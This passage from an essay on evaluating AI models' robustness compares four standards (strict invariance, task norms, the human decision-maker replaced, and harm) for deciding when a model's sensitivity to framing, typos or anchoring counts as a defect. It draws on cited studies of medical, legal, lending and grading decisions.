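People often err in the same direction too. The 80th birthday effect would not have appeared in national records unless many doctors leaned the same way. But a human average can hide sensitivities that differ between people. Suppose one word makes half of a hospital's doctors 10 percentage points more likely to order a test and the other half 10 points less likely. The average doesn't change, so the doctors look robust, although the word affects every patient's chance of being tested. A model that reacts as strongly as one of these doctors is no more erratic than that doctor. But if it replaces all of them, it will shift every patient's chance in the same direction, and the hospital will order too many tests or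 too few.

A developer who finds such an error can correct it everywhere at once. The error may be harder to notice, though, because no doctor's decisions differ from the rest.

### Which people to compare with

The human baseline can be the robustness of novices, experts or a whole institution. Suppose an irrelevant detail leads trial judges to a wrong decision in 10% of cases, and appeals correct half of these errors. A model that replaces only the trial judges should be wrong in no more than 10% of cases, provided appeals correct its errors equally often. A model that replaces both the trial judges and the appeals should be wrong in no more than 5%. If the trial and appeal courts rely on the same model, appeals may correct very few of its errors.

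In some workplaces, the relevant comparison is between people working with and without a model. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that evaluators should concentrate on teams of people and models. They cite research showing that making a model as accurate as possible on its own can make the team less effective, because people struggle to predict how a complex model will behave. When an irrelevant phrase changes a model's advice, a doctor may notice and still make the right decision, or may trust the advice and pass the error on to the patient.

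The human standard is incomplete until the evaluator specifies which people the AI is compared with. The natural choice is the people who do the work now, with the checks their decisions already get. If they do it badly, the evaluator needs to set a higher standard, as the British government did for self-driving vehicles.

### The charge of anthropocentrism

Millière and Rathkopf argue that evaluators are prone to two kinds of anthropocentric bias. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something else about the test caused it to fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a model can work out what somebody falsely believes. A model may fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability. The other bias is to dismiss a model's way of solving a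 problem because people solve it differently.

This argument is a reason to doubt that a model doesn't understand a task just because its answers shift where people's don't. The shift may have a cause unrelated to understanding, such as a preference for the last option in a list. A model may also reach steady and correct answers by a method no person would use.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner used the term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, the tendency to judge non-humans against an inflated picture of human competence. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a researcher with this bias might expect near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. An evaluator who assumes without testing that people ignore irrelevant numbers makes a similar error.

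The best answer to Millière and Rathkopf is to distinguish whether a model has an ability from whether people can rely on it. Their article addresses the first question, but a court buying sentencing software needs an answer to the second. If a dice roll leads the software to recommend a longer sentence, the defendant may spend longer in prison, whatever legal ability the software has. The court can call this a defect under its own rules without assuming that software should think like a judge.

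Measuring people also helps correct the bias Buckner described, because it shows how often people meet the standard themselves. An evaluator can accept all of Millière and Rathkopf's argument and still use a human baseline as evidence about current practice or about whether a change matters, but not as a test of understanding.

### Four alternative standards

| Standard | A sensitivity is a defect if | When it fits |
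|---|---|---|
| Strict invariance | The answer changes by more than it would if the input stayed the same | The two versions are certain to be equivalent |
| The norm of the task | The change makes the answer worse by the task's own rules or purpose | The task has clear rules, a correct answer or a stated purpose |
| The decision-maker replaced | The model shifts more than the person or institution doing the work now | Someone has to choose between a model and current practice |
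| Harm | The shift does more damage than the people responsible are willing to accept | Someone has to set a threshold or decide which faults to fix first |

Strict invariance is simple to apply, but it depends on the judgment that two versions are equivalent. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 24,070 moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas and counted any change of decision after reframing as instability, without using a human baseline. On average, 28.6% of decisions changed. Ordinary paraphrases changed about 11% to 23% of decisions in the three main models, all fairly small, so framing was not the only source of instability.

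Some of the reframings also don't seem equivalent to the originals. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator could reasonably remove the first post and keep the second.

The norm of the task is easiest to apply when written rules determine the answer. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models on decisions in healthcare, finance and education. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 and the lender required 680, so the correct decision was to refuse. Some prompts added a moving story about the applicant's hardship, and others added a neutral passage of similar length. Another version raised the score to 700, which made approval correct.

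The stories had almost no effect (*h* = 0.003). *h* measures the difference between two percentages, and near 50% a value of 0.003 is about 0.15 percentage points. The models responded appropriately to changed evidence in 82.2% of checks, so they were not just repeating one answer. Chun and Elkins contrast their result with effects of 0.3 to 0.8 in people, but those figures come from earlier studies of different tasks. The lending rule makes that comparison unnecessary. However, a real hardship story may contain relevant evidence, such as the loss of a job, and a lender whose rules allow for such evidence should want the model to respond to it.

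Comparing a model with the decision-maker it replaces is more useful when nobody can say exactly what the right answer is, or when current practice is unreliable. A model that passes this comparison won't make decisions more erratic, but it may still have faults that need fixing.

The harm standard takes account of consequences, which can be roughly estimated by multiplying the number of cases by the share of decisions made worse and the average damage from each. If typos cause a spam filter to misfile 2% of a million messages, at a cost of 5 cents each, the total is $1,000. If typos cause a benefits office to wrongly refuse 0.5% of 10,000 claims worth $3,000 each, the total is $150,000, which is 150 times as much damage even though a smaller share of decisions is affected. Such estimates require a view of which decisions are wrong, and the total doesn't show whether the same people, such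 as those with dyslexia, suffer most of the harm.

### Models that stand in for people

A model that simulates human respondents should be as sensitive as they are, so it can be too steady as well as too sensitive. If a new wording raises real voters' support for a tax by 10 points, a simulation that doesn't shift underestimates the effect by 10 points, and one that shifts by 30 overestimates it by 20.

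A prompt can make a model show more bias than the people it simulates. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tested whether models reproduce status quo bias, the tendency to prefer leaving things as they are. Models prompted to act like people reproduced the group's bias well, but models prompted to act with biases exaggerated it. The models also had difficulty predicting individual people's decisions.

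The best model for giving advice may not be the best for simulating people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to produce responses that people approve of. They tested how well both predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The version with further training usually did better on one-round games and simple gambles. The researchers suggest that further training makes models better at predicting behaviour that people endorse, but worse at predicting people who retaliate or hold a grudge.

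Training a model to simulate people can also weaken its other abilities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that models trained to match the spread of human answers also did so on new questions in the same subject area, but could become less capable in other ways, such as creativity. Whether models should preserve human framing effects or remove them, a question Lior and colleagues raise, therefore depends on what the model is used for. A model that simulates voters for a pollster needs those effects, but one that gives a patient medical advice does not need them.

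### Automated graders that see an earlier score

Sometimes we can tell from the task whether a sensitivity is a defect, without any evidence about people. In the grading experiment from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. Prompts that called the text a revision and gave a random, failing earlier score lowered the average grades of seven models. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's average barely changed.

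Human graders might well shift toward an earlier score too, and according to the paper, seeing earlier scores can sometimes help people whose ratings are inconsistent. But a new grade is meant to measure the quality of the current text, and the software already has the old grade. Suppose a text deserves a 4 and the first grader mistakenly gives it a 2. An independent second grade of 4 brings the average to 3 and reveals a two-point disagreement. If the first grade pulls the second down to 3, the average is only 2.5 and the disagreement shrinks to one point.

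The models did not always weigh the earlier score as evidence. When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, its average grade fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. A grader who treated the score as evidence should have lowered the grade more for the 1.0. On one summary, however, lower earlier scores did lead to lower grades.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on real messages that a company had to check for prohibited content. An earlier program had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it had no information about the earlier check, but only 25 when the prompt included the wrong label. In a separate set, GPT-4.1 labelled 167 messages correctly when the prompt included no earlier label. When the prompt included a wrong label, GPT-4.1 adopted it for 17 of those messages (10%).

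The experiment used only wrong labels. Correct ones would presumably have helped, so the effect on overall accuracy is unknown. But a second check is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, and copying them makes it worse at that. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier result prevented the drop in accuracy on the company's messages but didn't reduce the shift when it graded a summary. The most direct remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

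### Five cases

This table applies the four standards to a model whose answers shift in five situations.

| Change | Strict invariance | Norm of the task | Decision-maker replaced | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in a benefit claim | Defect if the meaning is clear | Defect, because spelling doesn't affect entitlement | Defect if the model shifts more than claims officers | Serious if people who spell badly lose money |
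| Answer labels in reverse order on an essay-marking form | Defect | Defect if marks from different forms must be comparable | Defect if the model shifts more than teachers | Smaller if every essay is marked on the same form |
| A random number before sentencing | Defect | Defect | Unclear, because experienced judges lack a reliable baseline | Serious, because defendants may spend longer in prison |
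| A sympathetic defendant in an appeal against conviction | Does not apply, because the facts differ | Defect unless the detail bears on guilt | Acceptable if the model shifts no more than judges | Serious, because the court may reach the wrong verdict |
| Survival or mortality wording before treatment advice | Defect if the wording carries no information | Defect if the advice should depend only on the rates | Acceptable if the model shifts no more than doctors | Serious if patients receive a treatment that suits them less |

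The two standards give the most different verdicts when people's answers also shift. Physicians shifted by 34 points in the lung cancer experiment, so a model that shifted by 20 would be defective by the norm of the task but steadier than the physicians. A hospital could reasonably use it while asking the developer to fix it. GPT-4 shifted by 63 points on a similar case and would probably fail both standards.

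The sympathetic defendant is harder to judge because the two versions describe different people. The judges' 35-point shift in the war-crimes appeal is too imprecise to justify approving a model that shifts by, say, 30. The task's norm also depends on the stage of the case. Remorse after a crime is usually weak evidence of whether the defendant committed it, but many courts are allowed to consider it in sentencing. So the same sensitivity could be a defect in a model that reviews convictions but appropriate in one that recommends sentences.

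Whether sensitivity to the reversed labels is a defect depends on how the school assigns the forms and uses the marks. If it uses each version of the form for half of the essays, the layout will raise or lower some students' marks. If it uses one version throughout, a preference for the last label may raise or lower marks generally, which matters more for deciding who passes than for ranking students.

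The random number is the clearest case against relying on human robustness alone. A dice roll is never a good reason for a longer prison sentence, whatever experiments on judges find. Yet an evaluator who used only human robustness as the standard would have to wait for a better experiment on experienced judges before deciding whether a model's sensitivity to the number is a defect.
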